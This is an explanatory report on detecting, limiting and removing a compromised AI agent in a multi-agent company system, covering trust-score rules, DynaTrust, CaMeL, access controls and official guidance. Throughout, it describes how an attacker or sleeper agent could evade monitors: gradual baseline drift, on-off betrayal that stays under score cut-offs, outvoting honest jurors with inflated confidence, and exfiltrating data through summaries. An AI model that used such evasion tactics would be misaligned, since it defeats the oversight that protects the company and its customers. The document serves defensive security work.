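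But somebody has to know that those new runs are honest. If an attacker takes over the records agent in the week it starts a new job, the company could treat the attacker's behaviour as normal. A patient attacker might wait for such a week, because staff expect the agent to behave differently then and are likely to dismiss alarms.

An attacker could also change the agent's behaviour gradually. When agents work in rounds, AcMAS updates its baseline after each one, keeping 70% of the old baseline and taking the other 30% from agents it currently considers normal. In a group of six, a compromised agent that escaped detection would contribute about 5% of the new baseline each round. The researchers leave gradual attacks as an open problem, but note that the attacker would have to avoid detection on every query for a long time. They suggest updating the baseline only with behaviour that the detector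 considers normal, but this may not help much because a gradual attack works by making each step look normal.

A detector designed around short experiments can find an agent suspicious just because it has served for a long time. *PropGuard* instructs its detector to prioritise agents whose memory contains passages beyond the original task, since an attacker may have planted them. After 500 tasks, the records agent's memory would be full of such passages, nearly all of them harmless.

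To tell whether the agent or its work has changed, the company could save 50 old tasks and have the agent repeat them after every approved update to its model, tools or memory. If its answers got worse, harder cases could not be the reason. The test would not expose a thief using a copy of the agent's key, because the real agent would still be taking the test. It would also miss a hidden trigger that none of the 50 tasks contained.

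## Trust scores that respond to betrayal

When an auditor catches the records agent betraying the company, the scoring rule determines how much trust the agent loses. Under the equal-weight score it loses almost none, and with 500 passes it would need 1,169 recorded failures to fall below a cut-off of 0.3. A designer can lower that number by making failures count for more or old evidence count for less. Honest agents fail audits too, so both changes can also make them lose more trust when they do.

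### Heavier failures and fading evidence

Suppose the company counts each failure ten times. With *g* passes and *b* failures, the score becomes

score = (*g* + 1) / (*g* + 10*b* + 2)

The records agent's score now falls below 0.3 after 117 failures, a tenth of the old number. But an agent with a long record can still betray many times before its score drops that far. With 5,000 passes, it would take 1,167 failures.

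Fading removes the advantage of a very long record. Suppose the company shrinks all its old evidence by 1.5% at each audit. A pass then loses half its weight after 46 audits, and the combined weight of an agent's passes can never exceed about 67. If failures also count three times, both the records agent and an agent with 5,000 passes fall below the cut-off after 39 failures in a row.

| Scoring rule | Failures in a row needed after 500 passes | After 5,000 passes | Long-run score of an honest agent that fails 20% of its audits |
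|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal weights | 1,169 | 11,669 | 0.80 |
| Failures count ten times | 117 | 1,167 | 0.29 |
| Evidence fades by 1.5% per audit | 80 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Evidence fades, failures count three times | 39 | 39 | 0.57 |
| Evidence fades, failures count ten times | 14 | 14 | 0.29 |

The last column shows how heavier penalties can hurt honest agents. An honest agent with a difficult job might fail a fifth of its audits, and a company that counts each failure ten times would eventually cut it off. Newcomers are also at risk, because under the tenfold rule without fading, one failure in an agent's first four audits lowers its score below 0.3. An honest agent that fails 2% of its audits has about an 8% chance of being cut off this way.

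The table counts recorded failures, so if the company audits a tenth of the agent's actions, 39 failures mean about 390 betrayals. An attacker who mixes good and bad work can last much longer. With fading and a triple penalty, an agent that betrays the company on one task in four keeps a score of about 0.5, so it would almost never reach the cut-off. Fading also helps an attacker recover, because the failures fade along with the passes.

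### Trust that falls faster than it rises

An older condition for resisting such on-off attacks comes from peer-to-peer video streaming, where a hostile user's computer can mix corrupted pieces of a video with good ones. Kang and Wu (2014), in *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks*, argue that a run of bad pieces must lower the sender's trust score by more than an equally long run of good pieces would raise it.

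This condition alone does not prevent an agent with a long record from remaining trusted after many betrayals. The equal-weight score already meets the condition whenever the score is above 0.5. At 0.998, a failure lowers the records agent's score 501 times as much as a pass raises it. The agent can still fail more than a thousand times and remain trusted, because with such a long record both changes are tiny.

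The formula that Kang and Wu propose goes further than their condition:

score = *e*^(−*ρ* × bad pieces) × good pieces / (good pieces + *η*)

Here *ρ* sets the penalty for a bad piece and *η* sets how slowly trust builds up. They prove that the formula meets their condition when *ρ* is greater than ln(1 + 1/*η*). In their simulations *η* is 1 and *ρ* is ln 2, so each bad piece halves the score. With these settings, the records agent's first failure would cut its score from 0.998 to 0.499, and its second would cut it to 0.25. Two failures would be enough whether the agent had 500 passes or 5,000. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (Valapu, Saha and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar approach for chip suppliers, whose reputation rises by addition and falls by multiplication.

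An honest agent that fails 2% of its audits reaches its second failure after 100 audits on average, and later passes would never bring its score back above 0.5. Kang and Wu therefore also let bad results fade, but more slowly than good ones. They use two cut-offs as well. A peer scoring 0.9 or more gets every request, one below 0.5 gets none, and one in between gets half. In their simulation, two cut-offs delivered more video than a single cut-off of 0.8, and the advantage grew when poor network connections made honest peers look hostile.

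### DynaTrust

DynaTrust, by Li and colleagues, applies a failure penalty to language-model agents. It keeps two totals for each agent, *α* for safe behaviour and *β* for unsafe behaviour, and the agent's score is *α* / (*α* + *β*). A safe instruction adds *c* to *α*, while an unsafe one adds *c* × *Ψ* to *β*. The factor *c* is larger for critical tasks, such as writing code, and the penalty *Ψ* is much greater than 1. Old evidence does not fade under this rule, so an agent with a longer good record can still fail more times before its score falls to a given level.

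DynaTrust uses a small language model to check whether each instruction that one agent sends another is safe. The model lets clearly harmless instructions through and refers the rest to a jury. DynaTrust picks jurors whose roles fit the subject and whose trust scores are high enough. Each juror estimates the risk on a scale from 0 to 1 and rates its confidence in that estimate. An estimate above 0.85 is a vote to block, weighted by the juror's trust score multiplied by its confidence. The verdict then changes the sender's trust score. If that score drops below 0.3, DynaTrust replaces the sender with a copy that has the same role but none of its memory.

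Li and colleagues tested this in four multi-agent frameworks with five models, using five ordinary programming tasks for every attack. They compared it with a strict rule that isolates an agent at its first failure.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Honest tasks wrongly flagged | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Isolation at the first failure | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
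| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

DynaTrust blocked slightly fewer attacks than the strict rule, but the agents completed almost as many tasks as they did with no defence. These figures exclude the roughly 7% of attacks that the models refused by themselves. The trust scores seem to have contributed a good deal. Without them, the rest of the system blocked about 80% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 6.6% of honest tasks, averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model.

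Even so, an attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with a 7.6% chance of success, would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

Li and colleagues also followed one sleeper through 100 turns that included 20 attacks. Its score dropped sharply when it attacked at turn 7, partly recovered during honest work, and dropped again at turn 34. DynaTrust removed the agent only at turn 69, when the score had reached 0.226. The jury could still block individual attacks during the 62 turns before its removal. But the sleeper had at most six good turns behind it when it attacked at turn 7, so removing an agent with 500 passes could take much longer.

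The attacks were also fairly easy to recognise, because Li and colleagues based them on AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests. The records agent's request for salary data is less obviously harmful, so the screening model might let it through. DynaTrust would then record the betrayal as a safe interaction and raise the agent's score.

The jury has a weakness too, because a compromised agent with a high score can sit on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes most jurors are honest, but an honest majority may not be enough, because jurors report their own confidence. If two honest jurors each have a trust score of 0.9 and are only 50% confident that an instruction is harmful, their votes have a combined weight of 0.9. The records agent, with a score of 0.998 and a stated confidence of 100%, would outvote them.

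The replacement step works against poisoned memory, because the copy starts without it, but not against a hidden trigger in the model.

### Several scores instead of one

A single score can hide a serious weakness behind good results elsewhere. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* therefore recommends reporting several measures, so that researchers can see which part of a system is vulnerable. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps five scores for each agent and uses them to decide what the agent may do. The scores roughly cover the agent's accuracy, cooperativeness, adherence to its role, accountability to others and compliance with the institution's rules.

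The agent's access depends mainly on its weakest score. Low accuracy pulls down the other four scores, because Nipu and colleagues treat accuracy as a prerequisite for them. The system then combines all five with an average that low values dominate. For example, four scores of 0.8 and one of 0.13 have an ordinary average of 0.67, but the system's average, with equal weights, is about 0.17. Each permission has its own cut-off, and the system withdraws the permission as soon as the combined score falls below it.

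The five scores follow the same kind of rule as the fading scores above. If an agent keeps passing a check at the same rate, its score settles around

*ρ* / (*ρ* + *ω*(1 − *ρ*))

where *ρ* is the probability that the agent passes the check and *ω* is the number of times each failure counts. On average, each check adds *ρ* to the good evidence and *ω*(1 − *ρ*) to the bad. Both kinds fade at the same rate, so the rate cancels out and affects only how quickly the score gets there. When failures count three times, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13.

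Nipu and colleagues simulated an agent that passed about 90% of every kind of check for 80 steps. Its pass rate on accuracy checks then fell to 30%, while it stayed as cooperative as before. With a trust score cut-off of 0.55, the system withdrew the agent's access after 3.1 steps on average. A system that measured only cooperativeness would never have withdrawn it.

The simulation used random numbers in place of real check results and involved no language models. Each step provided new evidence for all five scores. If a company checked one task in ten, 3.1 steps would be about 31 tasks.

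The method also assumes that a compromise shows up in at least one check. In the simulation it did, because the agent began to make confident mistakes. But if a patient attacker keeps the agent's assigned work as good as before, every *ρ* may stay the same, and so may every score. The method would catch such an attacker stealing data only if one of the checks covered where the agent sends it.

The quick response may also mean that honest agents' scores are too close to the cut-off. A healthy agent's accuracy score is only about 0.75, and two failures in a row would still leave it at roughly 0.7. Yet in half of the simulated runs the system withdrew access within two steps, so the combined score was probably much closer to 0.55 before the compromise. This could be because the scores lower one another. If low accuracy had its full effect on a second score of 0.75, that score would fall to 0.75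 × 0.75, or 0.56. An honest agent could then lose its access after a short run of bad luck, but Nipu and colleagues do not report how often access was wrongly withdrawn.

### Why keep records at all

A company could stop long records from protecting compromised agents by keeping no records, but its agents would then have to judge each message by its content, which makes them easier to mislead. *Epistemic Context Learning* measures how much a record can help. A model first reads how four peers answered five earlier questions and summarises how reliable each peer is. It sees a new question and the peers' answers only after writing this summary, so a persuasive new answer can't influence its view of their records.

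In the hardest version, one peer was always right and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 84.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly without the history and 96.7% with it. When the researchers then had the peer with the good record give a wrong answer and a peer with a bad record give the right one, accuracy fell to 46.7%.

These figures give a rough idea of when records are worth using. If accuracy without the history stays at 84.4%, the history helps Gemini 3 Flash as long as the trusted peer is compromised on fewer than about a quarter of the questions. Compromise is presumably much rarer than that in most companies. But the calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful, and an attacker would choose the questions where a wrong answer does the most damage.

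Models differ in how much they rely on their peers' records. GPT-5 mini's accuracy was 84.4% without the history, 85.6% with it, and 81.1% when the roles were reversed, so the records had little effect either way. The form of the summary also matters. When Gemini 3 Flash's summary could only name the most reliable peer, its accuracy was 97.8% with the history and 66.7% after the reversal. In this test, a shorter summary kept the benefit of the history and reduced the damage from the reversal, although small differences mean little with 90 test questions.

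The benefit was also smaller when the peers were ordinary models that all tried to answer correctly. On difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse with the history, scoring 90% with it and 92.5% without it. Records seem to help most when some peers are trying to mislead, which is also when an attacker has most to gain from taking over the peer with the best record.

### Deposits and proofs

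A company could also base trust on something other than an agent's record. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six grounds for trusting an agent: credentials from a third party, the agent's own claims, proofs, deposits, reputation and technical limits on what it can do. They conclude that none is enough alone. For high-impact actions, they recommend relying on proofs and deposits, with reputation as a supplement, partly because someone can manipulate an agent with an excellent reputation while it is working.

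The agent's owner can put up a deposit, which they lose if the company catches the agent misbehaving. Suppose a betrayal would bring the owner 400 and the company detects 80% of betrayals. The deposit has to exceed 500, because the owner would lose only 80% of it on average. A deposit of that size is as effective on task 501 as on task 1, so a long record cannot replace it. But it has no effect if nobody detects the betrayal. Hu and Rong also warn that large deposits may favour wealthy participants.

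Deposits are less useful after a takeover, because the company that runs the records agent would lose its deposit while the attacker would keep the customer database. The deposit could still compensate victims and give the company a reason to protect its agent.

A proof is technical evidence about what an agent did or what software it ran. Secure hardware, for example, can produce a signed statement identifying the program running on it. If someone replaced the model behind the records agent, such a statement could reveal the change immediately, however good the agent's record was. Prompt injection would be harder to catch this way, because the approved model is still running after it reads a hostile email. Hu and Rong point out that proofs guarantee integrity but not alignment, so an agent can correctly prove that it followed a harmful policy. Proofs can also take a lot of time and computation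 to produce, and someone must specify precisely what the agent has to prove.

### A public registry of agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for establishing trust between agents that have never met and belong to different organisations. It works on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, and has three registries. One gives each agent an identity, another collects ratings, and a third records independent checks of agents' work. A checker might put up a deposit and repeat the job, or supply a cryptographic proof that the agent did it correctly.

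The standard went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied its use on three blockchains until May 13. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three, so the study shows what can happen to a reputation system without deposits and proofs, but not whether they would work.

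Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as members of coordinated groups because their accounts received their first funds from a common source. A common source does not prove that one person controls the accounts, but the largest groups also reused scores and labels.

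A single rating could also move a score almost anywhere, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and a rating can be practically any number. If the records agent had 500 ratings of 100, one rating of −50,000 would bring its average down to zero. Even if the registry limited ratings to between 0 and 100, one top rating would lift the typical agent to a score of 90. Submitting a rating typically cost between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain, so an attacker who wanted an agent with a good score would have little need to take one over.

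Xiong and colleagues recommend linking each rating to a real payment or task and requiring a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. They also suggest replacing the average with a median or with an average that leaves out extreme values. This would protect honest agents from a single hostile review, but it could also protect a compromised agent, because the score would ignore the bad ratings from a rare betrayal. For example, if an agent has 500 perfect ratings, its median stays perfect until it has received 500 bad ones.

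An agent's identity in the registry is a token that its owner can transfer, along with the agent's reputation. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should connect the agent's operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and the evidence of its past behaviour. If the records agent's entry named its model, anyone could see that a replacement installed at task 501 had not earned the 500 passes. The entry would not change, however, if a thief copied the agent's key.

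## Limiting a trusted agent's access and removing it

Trust scores, deposits and proofs all leave gaps that an attacker could use. A company can also limit the damage with rules that ignore an agent's track record, so the records agent faces the same restrictions on task 501 as on task 1. An attacker would then gain little more by taking over an agent with a good record than by taking over a new one.

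The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other agencies for a total of six from five countries, describes what can happen without such rules. In its example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on what the procurement agent tells them. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can now change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

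### Access for one task at a time

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. Suppose task 501 is to correct one customer's postal address and confirm the change by email. The company could let the records agent read and edit that customer's record, and email that customer, until the task ends. Someone who controlled the agent during the task could leak one record instead of 100,000.

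A patient attacker could collect one record from every task. At 200 tasks a day, copying the whole database would take 500 days, compared with 50 days for the thief who copied 2,000 records a day, so the company would have ten times as long to notice.

The agent must not decide what access its task requires, because a compromised agent would ask for more than it needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to stop agents from changing their own privileges. They also want an expiry time on any access that one agent passes to another, and a record of who granted what.

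Least privilege is harder to apply when nobody can predict what a task will involve. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks the public how to set minimum access in such cases. It also asks how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, which was the problem with the professor's calendar.

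Ordinary access tokens describe permissions in broad categories, such as "read customer data", which is one reason a trusted agent's access is hard to limit. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes newer standards that could help. One lets a program request permission for a specific action. Another, still in development, passes the original permission along a chain of agents and narrows it at each step. If the records agent needed the total payroll for a budget, the payroll agent could then act with permission to release only that total, even though its own access covers every salary.

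### Credentials that expire

The longer a stolen key works, the more an attacker can do with it. NIST points out that an API key doesn't prove who is using it, and that companies often leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing these keys with credentials that expire when the job is done.

A thief who copies 2,000 records a day could copy the whole database with a key that lasts 90 days, but only about 83 records with a token that expires after an hour. A thief who could export the whole database in four hours would still get 25,000 records before the token expired, so the company also needs to limit how many records one token can fetch.

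Some systems make the agent prove with each request that it holds a secret matching its token, so a thief who finds only the token in a log file can't use it. None of this helps much against poisoned memory or a hidden trigger, because the agent keeps getting new credentials as usual.

### Checking every request

Under zero-trust architecture, which NIST described in Special Publication 800-207 in 2020, a system checks requests even when they come from inside the company's network or from a user who has already logged in. Many older systems treat such requests as safe. A policy decision point decides whether to allow access, and a policy enforcement point in front of the database carries out the decision. When the records agent asks for a customer's record, the decision point can check the agent's identity, its current task, and whether the customer is relevant to that task.

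The 2020 publication recommends granting access one session at a time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and recommend a central policy check on each request. In another of their scenarios, a customer-support system checks permissions only at start-up and reuses the results. An attacker compromises its scheduling component, uses functions that should have required a new check, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

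Zero trust still allows score-based access of the kind Nipu and colleagues simulated. A company worried about takeovers is probably safest if it lets a score remove access but never add any. The joint guidance is less consistent. It recommends lowering an agent's trust when its behaviour looks abnormal, but also suggests increasing access and autonomy in phases. Phasing is sensible protection against careless agents, because early audits tend to expose them, but it is also how the records agent came to have so much access. The company could resolve this by letting a good record widen the range of tasks it assigns an agent, while still limiting access within each task.

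### Rules for where data may go

The agent had permission for every step in the theft of the customer summary, so checking each request separately would not stop it. Information-flow rules track data across steps by labeling each piece with where it came from and who may receive it. Anything computed from that data inherits the label. The summary of the 200 largest customers would be labeled "internal" however the agent worded it, and the mail system would block it from being sent outside.

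Anything a language model reads in a session can affect what it writes later. Once the records agent has read one internal record, nobody can tell which of its later sentences depend on it, so a strict system has to label them all internal. The agent then can't write to any customer until it starts a new session.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids much of this by dividing the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. The second reads untrusted text, such as a customer's email, and extracts the values the program needs, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the company's policies before every tool call. A hostile email might cause the second model to return a wrong address,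 but it could not add a step that exports the database.

On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents against prompt injection, CaMeL completed 77% with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that vendors charge for.

The proof covers only what the policies forbid, and somebody has to write and maintain those policies. If the policy lets the records agent send any customer's details to any other customer, CaMeL will allow it. FIDES, a related design from Microsoft researchers in the same year, can pass narrow extracts from untrusted text, such as a yes-or-no answer, to the planning model. This helps with tasks where the next step depends on a document's contents, and an extract that short leaves an attacker little room to include an instruction.

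Both designs target prompt injection, but checking policies outside the model also helps against other routes to compromise. If a hidden trigger led the planning model to write a program that emailed the customer table to a stranger, the check could still block the email. A thief with a copy of the database key would bypass the checks unless the database accepted requests only from the software that runs them. Messages between agents must also carry the labels. Otherwise, the records agent could pass its summary without labels to another agent, which could then send it out.

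### A second approver

For the most serious actions, the company can require two approvals. If each approver has probability *p* of being compromised and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the chance that both are compromised is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 1% and no correlation, this is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Two approvers running the same model might plausibly have a correlation of 0.2, which adds 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99 and brings the total to about 21 in 10,000.

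| Correlation | Both compromised, per 10,000 | Chance that the second is compromised if the first is |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 6 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 21% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

The last column matters most after a takeover. If an attacker controls the records agent, and that agent's approval counts as one of the two approvals, another agent on the same model has a 21% chance of also being compromised.

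Adding more approvers on the same model barely helps. If the correlation comes from a fault that affects every copy of the model at once, a third copy lowers the figure only from 21 to about 20 in 10,000. Replacing the second approver with one on a different model would lower it much more if that cut the correlation to 0.05. Even different models aren't fully independent. In Lupinacci and colleagues' tests, one prompt worked on all 18 models.

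The formula also leaves out honest mistakes. If an approver sees only what the records agent reports about a new supplier, it may approve a fraudulent payment without being compromised. To be a useful check, the approver has to look up the supplier's details itself.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They say that sending data out of the network, for example, may need human approval, and that designers or operators must decide which actions need it. If the records agent could decide, whoever controlled it would classify the theft as routine.

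### Earning trust again after a change

The 500 passes are evidence about a particular combination of model, memory, tools and owner. The company could store them under a fingerprint of that combination, a short code computed from the agent's files that changes if the files change. After an update to the email tool, the fingerprint would no longer match, and the agent would have to earn its standing again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend related measures, such as requiring agents to prove that they are running unmodified code and allowing only approved versions of tools.

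Fingerprints work better for some parts than for others. A vendor can change a rented model without touching any file the company can see, so the company has to rely on the vendor's version number. A new owner may leave every file the same, so ownership needs its own entry. Memory changes after almost every task, so a strict rule would reset the agent's record each time. One compromise is to treat notes from the company's own systems as routine and review those that came from outside text.

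An updated agent can regain trust quickly. In the earlier example, a sound agent passed 99% of its audits and a careless one 90%. If the company starts out 50% confident that an updated agent is sound, 49 straight passes raise that confidence to 99%. If it starts out 95% confident, because most updates are harmless, 18 passes are enough. The records agent could complete that many tasks in a day.

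Those passes would show that the update hadn't made the agent careless, but they wouldn't have exposed postmark-mcp, because its hidden copies didn't change the agent's visible work. The company also has to examine the part that changed. It can compare the new code with the old, or run the tool on fake customer records in a sealed test system and watch where the data goes.

### What the limits cost

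People can't carefully approve everything agents do. If each of the company's six agents takes 200 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, approvals take ten hours a day. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which users click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. It compares this to an attack on login systems in which a thief sends so many login prompts that the victim eventually approves one.

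Requiring approval for fewer actions gives the reviewer more time to examine each one. If only 2% of 1,200 daily actions need approval, a person could spend five minutes on each of the 24 requests and finish in two hours. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions, which replace some of the separate requests. A compromised agent could submit a harmless plan and then do something else, so the system has to make sure the agent follows the plan.

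Requiring approval also slows work down. If an approver typically takes 20 minutes to respond, a task with three approvals takes an hour longer, and staff will be tempted to drop the requirement for an agent that has never caused trouble.

Some jobs need broad access. To find duplicate customer records, an agent may have to compare entries across the whole table. The company could let it do this in an isolated system with no email or internet connection, and have separate software release only the list of matches. A compromised agent could still hide some information in that list, but far less than a copy of the table would contain. This arrangement wouldn't suit an agent that has to discuss its findings with customers.

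The joint guidance also includes much stricter advice that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would never have given an agent access to its customer database. It would have avoided this risk by giving up most of what the records agent does.

### Removing a compromised agent

Suppose the company's monitoring raises an alarm and staff conclude that someone has taken over the records agent. They should revoke its credentials first, since isolating the agent doesn't stop an attacker from using a copied key. They also have to revoke any access the agent passed to others and any passwords or keys it could read. Staff could use a record of who granted what to find the access they need to revoke.

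Some tokens keep working after the company cancels them. A server can check the signature on many tokens without contacting the issuer, so it may accept a cancelled one. The thief can then keep using the token until it expires, which is another reason to give tokens short lifetimes.

Staff should then isolate the agent by cutting it off from its tools and other agents, stopping its scheduled jobs, and holding any messages that other agents haven't yet acted on. They should also save a copy of its memory before anyone restarts it, because that copy may be the best evidence of what happened. The logs will be more reliable if the agent could never write to them, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

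Isolating the records agent leaves the other five without a checker. Unless a person or a spare agent takes over that job, the company has to pause their work or let it through unchecked. A company that hasn't planned for this may hesitate to remove the agent.

Staff then have to find out what the agent wrote and whom it influenced after it was compromised, though they may not know when that was. If they use the CUSUM test, they usually estimate that the change began when the test's running total was last zero, but a patient attacker may have compromised the agent much earlier.

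If the takeover lasted a week, the agent took about 1,400 actions. One person would need 47 hours to review them at two minutes each. Staff should probably start with payments and emails to outsiders, where a quick response might still stop a transfer or warn a customer, and turn to the agent's audit verdicts soon after. Every pass or failure it recorded since the takeover is doubtful, so the company should recalculate the other agents' scores without those verdicts. The company should also search the other agents' memories for anything the compromised agent told them, including reworded copies.

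The company can then restore the agent's memory, and any affected records, from a copy made before the takeover. An older copy is more likely to be clean, but restoring it loses more legitimate work. If the takeover came just after task 500 but staff can't rule out that it happened as early as task 450, restoring from task 400 loses what the agent learned in up to 100 legitimate tasks.

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a stranger the customer database. Even small actions can be hard to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that was supposed to book gym classes but removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. Nobody had compromised that assistant, but a company cleaning up after an agent was taken over would face the same problem.

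### What a replacement inherits

The obvious way to replace a compromised agent is to start a new copy with the same model and tools, an empty memory and a new key. That is enough if the attacker stole the old key or poisoned the old memory. But a malicious email tool or a hidden trigger in the model would carry over to the replacement, and every other agent that runs on the same model would have the trigger too.

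The company therefore needs to know the cause before it decides what to keep. If it can't find out, it is safer to change everything it can: a different model, tool versions from well before the trouble began, an empty memory and new credentials. That is expensive, and a different model may do the job worse. The company also still has to check any other agents that use the original model.

An agent that replaces a removed one should start with the same record and access as any newcomer. If it takes over the old agent's name, other agents may keep deferring to it because their notes describe that agent as reliable. Giving the replacement a new name would help, as would correcting those notes.

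Readmitting the original agent makes the most sense when someone stole its key and staff have since removed the thief's actions from its record. In other cases, the company has less reason to readmit the agent than it would to readmit a suspended employee. The employee may deserve a fair hearing, and the company would lose their years of experience, but it can copy an agent's useful notes, check them and give them to another agent.

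### Official guidance in late 2026

Official bodies have said much more about limiting agents' access than about removing agents. The joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, tells organisations to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from the compromise of an agent. It also recommends a way to return an agent to an earlier version. But it leaves each organisation to decide the order of the steps and what a replacement may keep.

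OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, released a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. Several entries cover ways the records agent could be compromised. One is "Agent Goal Hijack", for which OWASP (2025) gives EchoLeak as an example. Another is "Identity & Privilege Abuse", in which leaked credentials let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. A third covers poisoned tools and other components. Keren Katz, who helped lead the project, said in the announcement that companies often don't realise agents are running in their systems (OWASP, 2025). A company can't revoke the access of an agent it doesn't know about, which is a good reason to follow the joint guidance's advice to keep a register of agents and refuse access to any that aren't on it.

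NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February 2026, mostly asks questions. It drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series that began with *Back to the Future*. NIST plans to produce a practical guide with worked examples, but the project page at its cyber-security centre, NCCoE, still lists the project as soliciting comments (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses in place of "AI".) The first phase covers agents inside a company and leaves out those that arrive from untrusted sources, so it would apply to the records agent but not to a stranger's agent that emails it.

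In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, which cover issuing, verifying and revoking them (Jadhav, 2026). The guidelines are written for cloud systems in general, but the records agent's tokens need the same protection. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems and the defences against them, which is open for comment until December 18.

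Guidance on responding to a compromise is the least settled. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) described NIST's work on the subject as "sketching the problem space". According to a NIST programme (2026) for an event that month, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services was to argue that every phase of the traditional response plan needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. The plan he cited has four phases: preparation, detection, containment and recovery, and a review afterwards. NIST had replaced that version in April 2025, as RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) notes. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has moved faster. Its *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes sample response plans that a company could adapt before an incident.
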